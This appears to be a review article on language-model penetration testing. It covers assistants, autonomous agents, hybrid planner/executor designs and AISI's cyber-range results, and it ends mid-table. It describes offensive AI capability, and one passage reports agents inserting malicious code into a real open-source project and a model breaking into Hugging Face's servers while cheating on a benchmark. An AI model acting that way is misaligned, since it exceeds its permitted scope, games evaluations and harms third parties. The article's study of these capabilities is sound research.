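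Novices' results depended heavily on how they used the assistant. Some pasted in a whole puzzle, asked for the solution, and asked again when the answer was wrong. This approach, which Tang and colleagues compare to playing a slot machine, worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' attempts overall. One contestant with no background in security instead asked the assistant to explain things, used the explanations to give it better tasks, and finished second among the contestants with no experience. That contestant said the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

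Contestants who knew more about security told the assistant things it couldn't have known. One strong team, for example, pointed out that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. The contest's puzzle-writer reviewed some of the conversations and thought such information steered the assistant towards plausible approaches. On hard puzzles, contestants who knew little about security tended to give the assistant too little context and then follow it into approaches that didn't work.

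Security knowledge alone wasn't enough. The highest scorers reported experience with both security and AI, while two of the three people who knew security but had little experience with AI solved one puzzle or none. Of those who knew little about security but had used AI a lot, 64% reached intermediate or high scores. That result probably overstates the value of being good with AI, because the study measured AI experience by how many security puzzles a person had already solved with its help, so people with high counts had also practiced solving security puzzles.

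There is little evidence on experts. Only three of the 41 contestants counted as security experts, and Tang and colleagues often grouped them with 16 people at an intermediate level. Happe and colleagues' study included only one professional. Among studies of complete beginners, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) also followed only one novice using CAI, and compared the results with those of 29 people who had attempted a national contest. It concludes that the tool made the field easier to enter, but one person's results can't show how often that would happen.

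*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) reports a larger experiment on defensive work, in which 58 people identified phishing emails or network intrusions with a model's help. With that help, they raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions. They relied on the model more when the task was complex, and its tone and apparent certainty affected how much they trusted it. If penetration testers react the same way, they will defer to an assistant most on complex steps, where they are least able to check its work.

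### Is the human worth the delay?

Assistants are slow because a person has to act at every step. *PentestAgent* (2024) reports that, for this reason, PentestGPT took longer overall than the paper's own, more automated system. An undergraduate and a PhD student operated PentestGPT, so a professional might have been quicker.

*APT-Agent* (2026), which introduces a competing autonomous system, counted any PentestGPT run that needed more than three human interventions as a failure. Under that rule, PentestGPT succeeded in 19% of runs and the new system in 84%. The result shows how badly PentestGPT does with little human help, but it isn't a fair test of an assistant.

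Tang and colleagues' contest provides stronger evidence against assistants. They gave the same puzzles to autonomous agents running on the same Claude models, and the best agent scored 4,900 points in about four hours of running time, enough for second place among the human teams. The contestants also had a capable model, but many of them limited what it could do by describing the problem badly or leaving out information it needed.

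A little expert help still improved the best agent's score. After the contest, its developers returned to the five puzzles it had failed and let a person step in occasionally. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700, enough to have won the contest. On one puzzle, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine with no display. A person told it to study the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the code.

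This favours human expertise, but it's a weak comparison. The people helping had built the agent and knew which puzzles it had failed. Tang and colleagues also don't report how many of the five the agent would have solved with another unaided attempt. The agent was also hardly an assistant in PentestGPT's sense, because it did nearly all the work and the person intervened only when it got stuck.

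The other argument for assistants is accountability, which Happe and Cito list among the unsolved problems that hold back wider use of language models in penetration testing. If an attack takes down a client's payroll server, the client will want to know who decided to launch it and why. When a tester has chosen every step, the client can ask that tester.

That answer is of little use if the tester didn't understand the step. Before Tang and colleagues' contest, most participants said they preferred to understand a command fully before running it. During the contest, the median time between the assistant's suggestion and the user's reply with the output was 23 seconds, including the time to run the command. Users rejected fewer than 1% of the commands. The suggestions didn't justify that much trust, since participants' main complaints included flawed reasoning and invented details. Even people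 with plenty of experience in security and AI behaved this way. The puzzle-writer thought users were often just passing commands and output between the assistant and the computer.

These contestants could refuse any command but almost never did. Contests encourage haste because time is short and a bad command damages nothing important. Professionals working on a client's network have more reason to read a command before typing it, but nobody has published a comparable record of how long they take.

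## How does an autonomous agent carry out a test, and how far does it get?

An autonomous agent does the work of both PentestGPT and its user by repeating a short cycle. This cycle is commonly ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", in which the model writes a little reasoning before each action.

In each cycle, the model reads the state of the test, picks an action and receives the tool's output. The state is what the scaffold gives the model: the goal, the machines it may test, the available tools, and a record of earlier actions and their results, which grows with each new output.

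Suppose a scan shows that a machine runs a website. The model might request the front page, identify the site's software from it, and look up that software's known flaws. Each choice depends on the output before it, so nobody plans the sequence in advance. The record is the model's only memory of the test, so any detail of the test missing from the record is lost.

The scaffold also needs a stopping rule. On a benchmark, a run usually ends when a program confirms success, such as by recognising a captured flag. Otherwise it ends at a limit on steps, time or tokens, or when the model signals that it has finished. A client's network has no flag, so an agent there could stop before trying all the good leads or continue long after exhausting them.

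### What changed when the person left the loop

Automation made testing faster, but the ability to repeat attempts matters almost as much. A program can make the same attempt a hundred times, which a person relaying the model's commands would not tolerate. Happe and Cito cite an example from outside penetration testing, in which Sean Heelan asked OpenAI's o3 model 100 times to look for one kind of memory error in a part of the Linux kernel. Eight runs found a real, previously unknown vulnerability. Happe and Cito take this as a sign that models are capable but unreliable. An 8% success rate can still be useful if a person or program can tell the eight good answers from the rest.

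One drawback of removing the person is that the record keeps growing, and the model must reread it in every cycle. If each cycle adds 2,000 tokens, the record reaches 200,000 tokens after 100 cycles, and by then the model has read about 10 million tokens in total. A record that long would have overflowed a typical context window in 2024. Many scaffolds now use context compaction, which replaces older parts of the record with a summary. The summary may omit a detail that looked trivial, such as a username, but that the agent needs 40 steps later.

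The other drawback is that no human catches the agent's mistakes. The agent can easily catch some itself, since a badly written command usually produces an error message. Happe and Cito summarise a 2025 experiment on a corporate-style network in which models often repaired their own commands. But misreading a result produces no error message, so an agent that decides a password is wrong when the server was merely busy may drop its best lead and never return to it.

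Even rare mistakes matter in a long test. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't recover from an error, will complete a 32-step attack only 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 72% of the time. Real agents do recover from some errors, so these figures are only an illustration, but they help explain why an agent can have every skill a test requires and still fail it.

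He and colleagues report a similar gap in CyberGym-E2E, a benchmark in which an agent must find a flaw, prove it is real and write a fix. The end-to-end success rate was 7.6%, compared with 82.3% when the agent only had to write the fix. According to the survey, most of that gap comes from the difficulty of finding the flaw, so compounding errors explain only part of it.

### Four phases, according to one survey

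A July 2026 survey by He and colleagues divides the field's short history into four phases. In their account, each phase solved the previous phase's main problem and then ran into a new one.

| Phase | Years | What changed | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only reasoning | 2023 | A model plans the test and a person runs the commands | The system can't act by itself |
| Single agents with tools | 2023–2024 | The model runs the tools directly | The record grows until reasoning degrades |
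| Several agents | 2024–2025 | Specialised agents divide the work, so each has a shorter record | Training data is scarce, which limits agents to techniques human testers already know |
| Reinforcement learning | 2025–2026 | Training rewards success that a program can check | Successes are rare, so training takes many costly attempts |

The last phase uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR starts with a language model that can already read error messages and write code, whereas older reinforcement-learning systems for penetration testing had to learn everything by trial and error. The model attempts a task, and a program checks whether it captured the flag or gained administrator privileges. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. The model doesn't need human solutions to imitate. According to He and colleagues, some agents have found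 attack strategies that nobody had documented.

Several of these agents are trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a score of (r − m) / s, where r is its reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in eight succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the success scores about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. Training then pushes the model towards the success and slightly away from the failures.

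Rare successes are a serious problem because if all eight attempts at a task fail, each one's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about the task. Each attempt also needs a fresh copy of the target, which is slow and expensive when the target is a whole network.

Autonomous agents do well on narrow tasks. The survey reports that PrivEx-LLM, a 2026 agent that tries to gain higher privileges on a single machine, had a 95.8% success rate at a hundredth of the usual cost. Another agent, Penetron, outperformed models ten times its size at turning plain-language requests into commands. The agents in the survey's reinforcement-learning group all run on open models, probably because researchers outside the big AI companies can't retrain the strongest closed models this way.

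### Where the sequence breaks down

Systems did not appear strictly in the order of the four phases. Happe and Cito's chronology begins in July 2023 with a prototype by Happe and colleagues that attacked a Linux machine autonomously, running its own commands. PentestGPT, the survey's example of the text-only phase and the best-known system that couldn't run its own commands, came out a month later.

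The survey's table doesn't fit the phases well either. It labels PentestGPT "tool-augmented", and none of the general-purpose systems has the "text-only" label. Of the 11 systems labelled tool-augmented, seven date from 2025, after that phase had supposedly ended. The table also lists Cipher, a 2024 model, as RLVR-trained, although it learned from about 300 written solutions to practice machines and RLVR is supposed to make learning from human solutions unnecessary.

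The bottleneck that He and colleagues assign to the third phase is also doubtful. They say that multi-agent systems learn from human demonstrations, but the table lists almost none of those systems as having special training. Most use off-the-shelf models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, with different instructions for each agent. They may well be limited to what people have written about hacking, but a single agent running on the same model has the same limit.

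The phases are best read as a list of problems and the remedies researchers tried, many of them at the same time. They don't reliably show which design is strongest today, because some of the most impressive recent results came from a simple single-agent loop.

### The UK's test networks

The best public evidence of how far autonomous agents get comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. An agent has to complete a chain of 32 steps to take over the network. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours.

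In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the chain, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress near that limit. It couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office part of that network, so the failure is little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

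Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved both ranges by May.

The scaffold for The Last Ones was simple. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a standard ReAct-style agent in the original evaluation, with a penetration tester's usual software and some extra security tools. Context compaction allowed long runs to continue. If AISI kept this design for Mythos Preview, a loop from the survey's second phase was enough for a sufficiently capable model to take over a small network.

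AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network in three separate parts, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Unlike The Last Ones, which contains weaknesses planted for the agent to find, Zero Energy has no deliberate way in, so an agent has to find one that its builders missed.

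The agents began with a connection to the network but no user accounts, and their goal was administrator control of the research section. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help.

| Model | Range | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
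| Mythos Preview, May version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Not reported |
| Mythos Preview, May version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The number of runs is small, so a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of solving all 12. But luck can't plausibly explain the gap between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time.

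How the models succeeded may matter more than the score. AISI found that they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it hadn't seen on its earlier ranges. Happe and Cito's pattern-matching explanation fits The Last Ones fairly well but seems less complete for a network with no planted weakness to recognise.

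### The conditions behind the December result

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which are meant to stop people from using the models for hacking, so the results don't represent what an ordinary user could get the public versions to do. The range's machines ran automated protection, but no security team or AI system responded to alerts. AISI also turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they didn't work well on simulated machines, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

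An error in the network's setup also let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, which AISI had not intended. The Last Ones starts at a similar point, because AISI's ranges assume that the attacker already has access to the network. Neither range therefore provides good evidence that a model can break into a company from the internet.

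Other differences from real networks could make Zero Energy either easier or harder. The network is small and keeps everything on its own premises, while most organisations rely on cloud services for logins and security. It has no employees to trick, and none of the forgotten servers and old software that accumulate in a real company and often give a tester the easiest way in. AISI thinks that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results, so the Astra scores probably understate what these models can do.

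The lack of defenders is the biggest limitation. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests of offensive AI should include people or systems that fight back. An agent can be noisy for 15 hours on an undefended network, while a real security team might disconnect it after one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by an AI security company, gives some idea of how much this could matter. GPT-6 Astra was better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in, scoring 100% on simulated network attacks, but it was barely better at avoiding detection, scoring 52% on evasion compared with Sol's 51%.

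Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack "fully hardened targets", which seems to contradict AISI's findings. However, the two organisations used different targets, and "hardened" has no standard meaning. Zero Energy had strong security controls, but with some protections off and internal services exposed by mistake, it was easier to attack than its designers had planned.

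The distinction affects how OpenAI classifies its models. One way a model can qualify for OpenAI's "Critical" cyber capability rating is by being able to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI thinks its results support that rating for both Astra models. The results closely match the definition if Zero Energy counts as a hardened target.

A range also leaves out much of what a client pays a penetration tester for. An agent solves Zero Energy by finding one route to one goal, but a client usually wants to know about as many weaknesses as possible, how serious they are and how to fix them.

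Scope matters a great deal outside a sealed network, but hardly at all inside one, where an agent can't attack someone else's machine by mistake. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that in July 2026, agents in AISI's own tests tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The same month, Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had broken into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark.

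### Earlier judgements that autonomy was far off

In 2021, Mirsky and colleagues doubted that programs able to work through an organisation's network by themselves would appear soon. Their doubt was reasonable, because ChatGPT didn't yet exist. But by 2023 the first language-model agent was attacking a single Linux machine, and Mythos Preview took over a small simulated company less than five years after the forecast.

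He and colleagues' survey concludes that agents exploit fewer than 15% of real vulnerabilities even with a description of the flaw, and that reasoning across several machines remains largely unsolved. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the survey's own report that GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of 15 vulnerabilities. The second was already doubtful when the survey appeared, because Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones three months earlier.

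The survey's average of the best reported scores falls from 30% in 2023 to 25% in 2024 and below 15% in 2025 and 2026, partly because researchers keep making the benchmarks harder. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that agents are getting worse.

Even AISI has struggled to keep up with the models' progress. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, but it was defeated in its first test. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to last much longer.

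Al-Sinani and colleagues make a more cautious judgement that is harder to dismiss: no near end-to-end system achieves full autonomy in realistic settings. The Astra models were certainly autonomous on Zero Energy, since nobody helped them after they were given the goal. Whether the setting was realistic depends mostly on how important one considers the lack of defenders.

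## How do hybrid systems divide the work among their parts?

A hybrid system splits up the jobs that one model does in a simple agent: planning the attack, writing the commands, reading the output and deciding whether the attack worked. These jobs may be handled by separate sessions of the same model that differ only in their instructions and the information they receive.

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides any automated tester into three parts. The planner chooses the next task. The executor turns that task into commands and runs them. The perceptor converts the raw output into a form the planner can use. Some systems add a verifier, which checks whether a task succeeded or whether a reported weakness is real.

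Five published systems fill these roles in different ways:

| System | Who chooses the next task | Who carries it out | Who interprets the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttacker | A planning model | Software, on the models' instructions | A summarising model |
| HPTSA | A planning agent, then a team manager | Six specialist agents | The specialists, then the team manager |
| Incalmo | A model, from a short list of broad tasks | Ordinary code | Ordinary code |
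| CHECKMATE | A planning algorithm lists the options and a model picks one | An agent with prepared instructions | Fixed rules or a model |
| PentestGPT (2026) | A supervising model | An executing model with tools | The executing model, subject to checks by code |

### Several models with one job each

*AutoAttacker* (2024) describes a loop with a summariser, a planner and a navigator. In each round, the summariser combines the previous summary of the situation with the newest output, and the planner proposes an action based on the updated summary. The navigator then consults the model again to decide which action to run. The system can also look up outside knowledge.

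The planner receives a summary instead of the growing record, so its input stays short however long the test runs, but each round takes three model calls where a simple agent makes one. As with context compaction, a dropped detail is usually lost permanently, because the summariser works from the previous summary, not the full record.

*VulnBot* (2025) divides the test into three phases (reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation) and has five modules. A planner lays out the tasks, using relevant material found by a memory retriever. A generator writes the commands and an executor runs them. A summariser passes the findings from each phase to the next.

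VulnBot represents its plan as a graph, so a task can depend on more than one finding. Logging in to a database, for example, might require a password from one machine and a network route through another. The original PentestGPT's task tree handles such cases awkwardly because each task has exactly one parent. The graph also lets VulnBot identify tasks that don't depend on each other and run them in parallel. The VulnBot paper says the graph fixes the tree's trouble with returning to earlier tasks as well. That seems wrong, because the paper describes the graph as acyclic, meaning it has no loops, so the system has to redraw the plan to go back.

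When a task fails, VulnBot identifies whether the tool or the strategy was at fault and chooses a remedy to match. This is more sensible than retrying everything, since rewriting a command won't help if the strategy is wrong. He et al. report that about 20% of failures came from errors in calling tools rather than from poor reasoning.

PenHeal adds an instructor, which supplies reference material to the component that writes the commands. Huang and colleagues found that this made the commands more stable than those of systems without such help. After the attack, in a second stage that few other systems attempt, an adviser and an evaluator work out which fixes to recommend when the client can't afford all of them.

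The main weakness of this kind of division is that findings get lost between modules. Huang and colleagues saw cases where reconnaissance results never reached the component choosing the exploit, and where agents repeated work another module had already finished. They attributed 22% of looping and repetition to components that didn't share their state, and 68% to instructions with no clear stopping point. When they made the modules pass results to each other in a structured form, the subtask completion rates of AutoAttacker, PentestGPT and PenHeal each rose by 12 to 16 percentage points. The single models in their study, which had no modules to pass messages between, generally kept track of context better than the unmodified hybrids.

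Dividing the work between a planner and executors can still help when the executors lose some context. D-CIPHER, described by He and colleagues, is a system for capture-the-flag puzzles whose planner hands subtasks to executors. Each executor starts afresh and keeps only the five most recent messages. D-CIPHER solved 19% of the puzzles in one collection, and 14% when its developers removed the planner.

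### Specialists under a coordinator

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) describes HPTSA, a system that attacks websites and divides the work by expertise. A planning agent explores the site and decides which pages and kinds of weakness look promising. A team manager then chooses a specialist to send, and reads what earlier specialists did before choosing the next.

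There are six specialists. Four each focus on one kind of web flaw, one runs a particular scanning program, and one is a generalist. Each has its own instructions and tools, and five or six reference documents.

The system divides the work this way because single agents that start on one type of attack struggle to back out and try another, as the same group had found in earlier work. In a team, each specialist tries its one kind of attack, reports back and stops, and the manager handles any change of direction.

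On one website, for instance, the manager sent the first specialist three times, and each run got further than the one before. The second specialist failed three times, but its failures showed which administrative pages were worth attention. The manager gave the third specialist a narrower assignment on those pages, and it succeeded on its first run.

Zhu and colleagues tested the team of agents on 14 flaws in real web software, all published after GPT-4's training data ended. They call these "zero-day" vulnerabilities because the agents weren't told about them, although the flaws were already public. With GPT-4, now a very old model, the team exploited 42% of the flaws in at least one of five attempts, twice the rate of a single agent.

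They also removed parts of the team to see what mattered. Replacing the specialists with a generalist halved the 42% figure, and taking away the reference documents cut it by a fifth. Sending specialists at random, with no planner or manager, cut it to a sixth, or about one flaw in 14. This shows that sending the wrong specialist hurts performance, but random choice is a very weak baseline, and a simple checklist might have done nearly as well as the manager.

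A run cost $4.39 in model fees, and only 18% of individual runs succeeded, so each success cost about $24. The team failed when the vulnerable page was hard to find, such as one not mentioned anywhere on the website, and having more specialists doesn't help if no agent finds the right page.

### A model that states intentions and code that carries them out

In all these systems, models still write the commands. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested such systems on networks of many machines, and they performed poorly. The best was a simple agent whose instructions the researchers had written with an expert at an AI company. Depending on the model and the network, between 47% and 90% of its commands had nothing to do with a workable attack. Even when it chose a relevant task, it often carried it out incorrectly. Its record also filled up with irrelevant output, including more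 than 30,000 characters of file paths from a single command.

Incalmo therefore takes command-writing away from the planning model. The model can ask for five things:

- scan a network
- move to another machine
- gain higher privileges
- search a machine for useful information
- copy data out

It writes its plan as a short program of these requests, and ordinary code translates each one into actions using standard security tools.

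Three services support the model. One keeps a structured record of the network, which the model can query to find, for example, public-facing machines. Another uses the information gathered so far to work out possible routes to a target. The third maintains reliable connections to machines the system has taken over.

On one test network, which imitates the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, Incalmo's model made every strategic decision but never had to write an attack. The model requested a scan, and Incalmo's code reported vulnerable web servers. The model chose one, which was a dead end, and then another, where a search found login details for the company's databases. It then requested the data.

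Singer and colleagues compared Incalmo with the simple agent on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, running both systems on Claude Sonnet 4. Incalmo captured at least one target in 37 networks and the simple agent in three. Each system had five attempts per network and needed to succeed only once, which is a generous standard, but Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks. It captured every target on only nine networks, partly because the model sometimes stopped after the first one without checking for other routes.

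The broad tasks seem essential. When Singer and colleagues replaced them with 19 narrower ones, such as reading a file, Incalmo failed on all ten networks they tried, whichever of the ten models it used. Removing the model's access to the network record and the route-finding service had a smaller effect, reducing the number of networks on which Incalmo succeeded by between one and five.

They also tried replacing the code that carries out the tasks with agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system failed on all three networks tested when all five were replaced, but it could still succeed when only one was, depending on which one. The experiment is probably a poor guide to what agents can do now, because each replacement agent had only ten interactions to finish a task and current models are far better at this work, as their success on AISI's ranges shows.

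The big advantage of Incalmo's design is that its actions are bounded. The planning model can't invent commands, and anyone can read the list of possible actions before the system starts. The drawback is that the system is limited by its library. Incalmo handles known vulnerabilities, and somebody has to add each new technique. Singer and colleagues built both the library and the test networks, so the library probably fits those networks better than it would fit others.

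### A planner that lists the possible moves

Wang and colleagues started from a different problem, which was that Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, did not work methodically. In their tests it outperformed the specialised penetration-testing systems they compared it with, but it would check every port on a machine in one session and only the thousand most common in another, or spend a long time preparing one attack and then abandon it for something unrelated.

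CHECKMATE uses a classical planner, a type of program much older than language models, to structure the plan. Each action in a classical planner has preconditions (facts that must be true before the action is possible) and effects (facts that become true afterwards). For example, identifying a website's software has the effect "this site runs program X". That fact is a precondition for every test specific to program X, so all those tests become available at once and the planner can't overlook one.

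Ordinary classical planning assumes that the effects are known in advance, which is hopeless for penetration testing because nobody knows what a scan will find until it has run. CHECKMATE lets an action have an unknown effect and fills it in later. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The planner compares the known facts with its library and lists the actions that are possible now.
2. A language model picks one from the list.
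3. An agent carries it out, following instructions prepared for that action. The planner fills in details such as the target's address, so the model can't get them wrong.
4. Fixed rules translate the output into new facts if it has a predictable format. Otherwise, a model does so.

In Wang and colleagues' published algorithm, the planner determines which steps are possible and the model chooses the most promising one, although they write that the planner selects the next step. If the planner finds a complete route to the goal, it follows that route. This split is reasonable because checking preconditions takes only logic, while guessing which of 20 possible attacks will work takes the kind of general knowledge that models have.

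The structure made the agent faster, cheaper and more consistent. On 20 tasks that both systems could complete, CHECKMATE averaged 7.75 minutes and $0.68, less than half of Claude Code's time and cost. When Wang and colleagues repeated tasks three times, CHECKMATE succeeded every time, while Claude Code failed at least once on a quarter of the tasks. In one case, CHECKMATE needed three steps and Claude Code needed 26.

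They also tried two simpler remedies. One gave Claude Code a searchable library of more than 14,000 tool descriptions, and the other had it keep its plan in a structured file. Both made it more efficient, but neither helped as much as the planner. The targets were single vulnerable applications, so these results provide little evidence about moving through a large network.

A reviewer can also see from CHECKMATE's plan which facts the system had recorded as true, which actions those facts allowed, and which one the model picked. With Claude Code, the reviewer would have to reconstruct this from pages of text.

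A classical planner is guaranteed to find a valid sequence of actions if one exists, but only using actions that someone has written down, and only if its facts are correct. If the language model misreads some output and records that a site runs program X when it runs program Y, the planner will produce a logically valid plan for attacking the wrong program.

### When the network doesn't fit the plan

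Both Incalmo and CHECKMATE risk getting stuck on a network that their designers didn't anticipate. If CHECKMATE's algorithm runs out of actions before reaching the goal, it reports the challenge as unsolvable. A person or a current model might instead write a new tool, as the Astra models did on AISI's Zero Energy range. Wang and colleagues themselves call fixed sets of actions and states too restrictive.

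Some indirect evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Incalmo's three failures were all on networks that needed one scan from outside and another from inside. For example, a database server might be invisible from the internet but visible from a web server next to it. The system didn't seem to account for how a scan's results depend on where it starts, so it never found the machine it needed. Singer and colleagues think that extending the route-finding service to represent the boundaries between parts of a network could solve this. Until someone makes that change, the model has to work around the gap.

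Huang and colleagues saw a related problem in systems that followed their plans in a fixed order. These systems often stalled while trying to gain higher privileges or continue after a break-in, because they didn't revise the plan when a step failed. Letting the agent reorder its goals helped AutoAttacker more than the other four changes the researchers tested.

Neither study compares a fixed task graph with a flexible one on the same unfamiliar network. The failures in Singer and colleagues' study could be due to the model as much as the structure, and Huang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Rigid plans can stall, but these studies don't show how often they would with a current model, or how much of the problem a planner that can revise its own graph would avoid.

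### Code that checks the work

In the 2026 version of PentestGPT, the models are free to choose and carry out attacks, but a deterministic controller decides what goes into the official record of the test. The controller is ordinary code that accepts or rejects what the models propose. Lovelace describes how one cycle works.

The controller prepares a briefing from information in a database. The briefing includes the open tasks, the four most recently closed tasks, six recent observations and any older findings that the open tasks depend on.

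**The supervisor proposes one task.** The supervisor is a model that reads the briefing and either selects a task or proposes that the test is complete. It can add only one new task at a time and must select it immediately. Each task has one of six types: discover, enumerate (list what is there), test, exploit, verify or recover. Each task also has a target, an objective, a list of the tasks it depends on and a completion condition.

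The controller checks the proposed plan against its rules, including those on scope and dependencies. If the plan passes, the controller assigns the task to the executor.

The **executor**, a second model with access to tools, carries out each task. It receives the task, the findings that led to it and, if earlier attempts failed, up to two observations from those attempts and one note about what went wrong. It receives no information about the rest of the test. It returns its result in a fixed format.

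The controller checks that each observation is an exact, unbroken piece of text from the real output of a command or tool. If it is, the controller saves the observation and the next cycle begins.

Suppose the executor reports that it has found an administrator's password. If the password appears in the output of a command it ran, the controller can accept the evidence. If the model made the password up, there is no matching text and the controller rejects it. This check takes little computation, needs no judgement and guards against invented findings, one of the most worrying problems with using a language model in a penetration test.

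### Why the record is kept outside the models

The database is the only memory that lasts from one cycle to the next. Both models start every job in a new session, and the system keeps their summaries only for debugging. Each session needs a new briefing and every task needs at least two model calls, but this design has several advantages over letting a model remember the test.

Storing details in a database prevents the losses and changes that can occur in a model's running summary. Keeping observations separate from the model's conclusions also stops errors from spreading. If a model wrongly concludes that a server is secure and writes this in its running summary, it will read that conclusion again in every later cycle. In PentestGPT, the conclusion can become an observation only if the same words appear in a tool's output.

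Lovelace could also resume some long runs that had paused at the model provider's usage limits, because everything essential was stored in the database rather than in a session. A client or reviewer could use the same database to trace a finding to the output that supports it.

An early discovery can drop out of the supervisor's briefing even though it is still in the database, and the supervisor might then ask for the same work again, as PentestGPT's documentation warns. Lovelace saw a different problem on a longer target: the supervisor kept dividing the same two parts of the machine into ever smaller tasks until it ran out of decisions. The one-task-at-a-time rule may encourage this, because the supervisor never has to set out a full route to the goal, but nobody has tested that explanation.

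Deterministic code can also be consistently wrong. One of the controller's rules checked whether a task's description matched its type. When the supervisor wrote a task that included the words "do not read the flag", the rule treated this restriction as a proposal to read the flag and rejected the task. A language model would probably have interpreted the sentence correctly. Lovelace fixed the fault.

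### Real evidence and true findings

PentestGPT's exact-match rule confirms that quoted evidence appears in the tool output, but not that the finding is true. For example, a scanner might print "possibly vulnerable" about a server that was patched last week. If the executor copies those words exactly, the controller will accept them. The controller will also accept an exact quote that the model has misunderstood.

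A verifier must also check whether the evidence supports the claim. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes a system that does this in stages. It first withholds any claim that has no evidence. It then applies 27 deterministic code checks, each written for a particular class of weakness, to test whether the evidence is of the kind that would demonstrate that weakness. Finally, it uses several separate model calls to try to refute each remaining claim.

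Finally, the system breaks the claim into smaller parts and gives one of four verdicts: a supported finding, a true but harmless observation, insufficient evidence or an invalid claim. The second verdict is useful because many scanner reports are accurate but don't matter. For instance, a server may reveal its version number without that giving an attacker a way in.

The system similarly reports two severity scores, one for the impact the test demonstrated and one for the greatest impact the weakness could theoretically have. If an agent used a flaw to read one harmless file, the client can see that the test proved only this, but that the same flaw might expose the payroll records.

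This check is more demanding than PentestGPT's, but it can fail in more ways. The 27 pieces of code can only detect the classes of weakness they were written for, a limit Mayoral-Vilches also sees in XBOW's automated checks. The refutation stage is more flexible, but it adds several model calls per claim, and its value depends on the models making different mistakes. If three models each have a 30% chance of missing a false claim, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time. If all three calls go to the same model and it tends to repeat its mistakes, the figure could be close to 30%.

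## Does performance depend on the architecture or on the model?

A new penetration-testing system may beat an older one because it has a better scaffold or a better model. In experiments that change one and hold the other fixed, moving to a newer model usually helps about as much as choosing a better scaffold. A few scaffolds add a great deal, but many do worse than an ordinary coding agent with a terminal and a short prompt.

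### Six systems and seven kinds of task

Huang and colleagues compared three models working alone (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash) with three hybrids. All the hybrids ran on GPT-4, so comparing them with GPT-4 alone shows what their architecture contributed. The targets were 14 practice machines, each divided into 8 to 22 subtasks.

The main measure was the subtask completion rate, the number of subtasks a system completed divided by the number it faced. It counts partial progress, such as finding a password but failing to take over the machine. The last row of the table gives the total number of times a person had to intervene.

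| Task | GPT-4 | Claude | Gemini | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100% | 100% | 63% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
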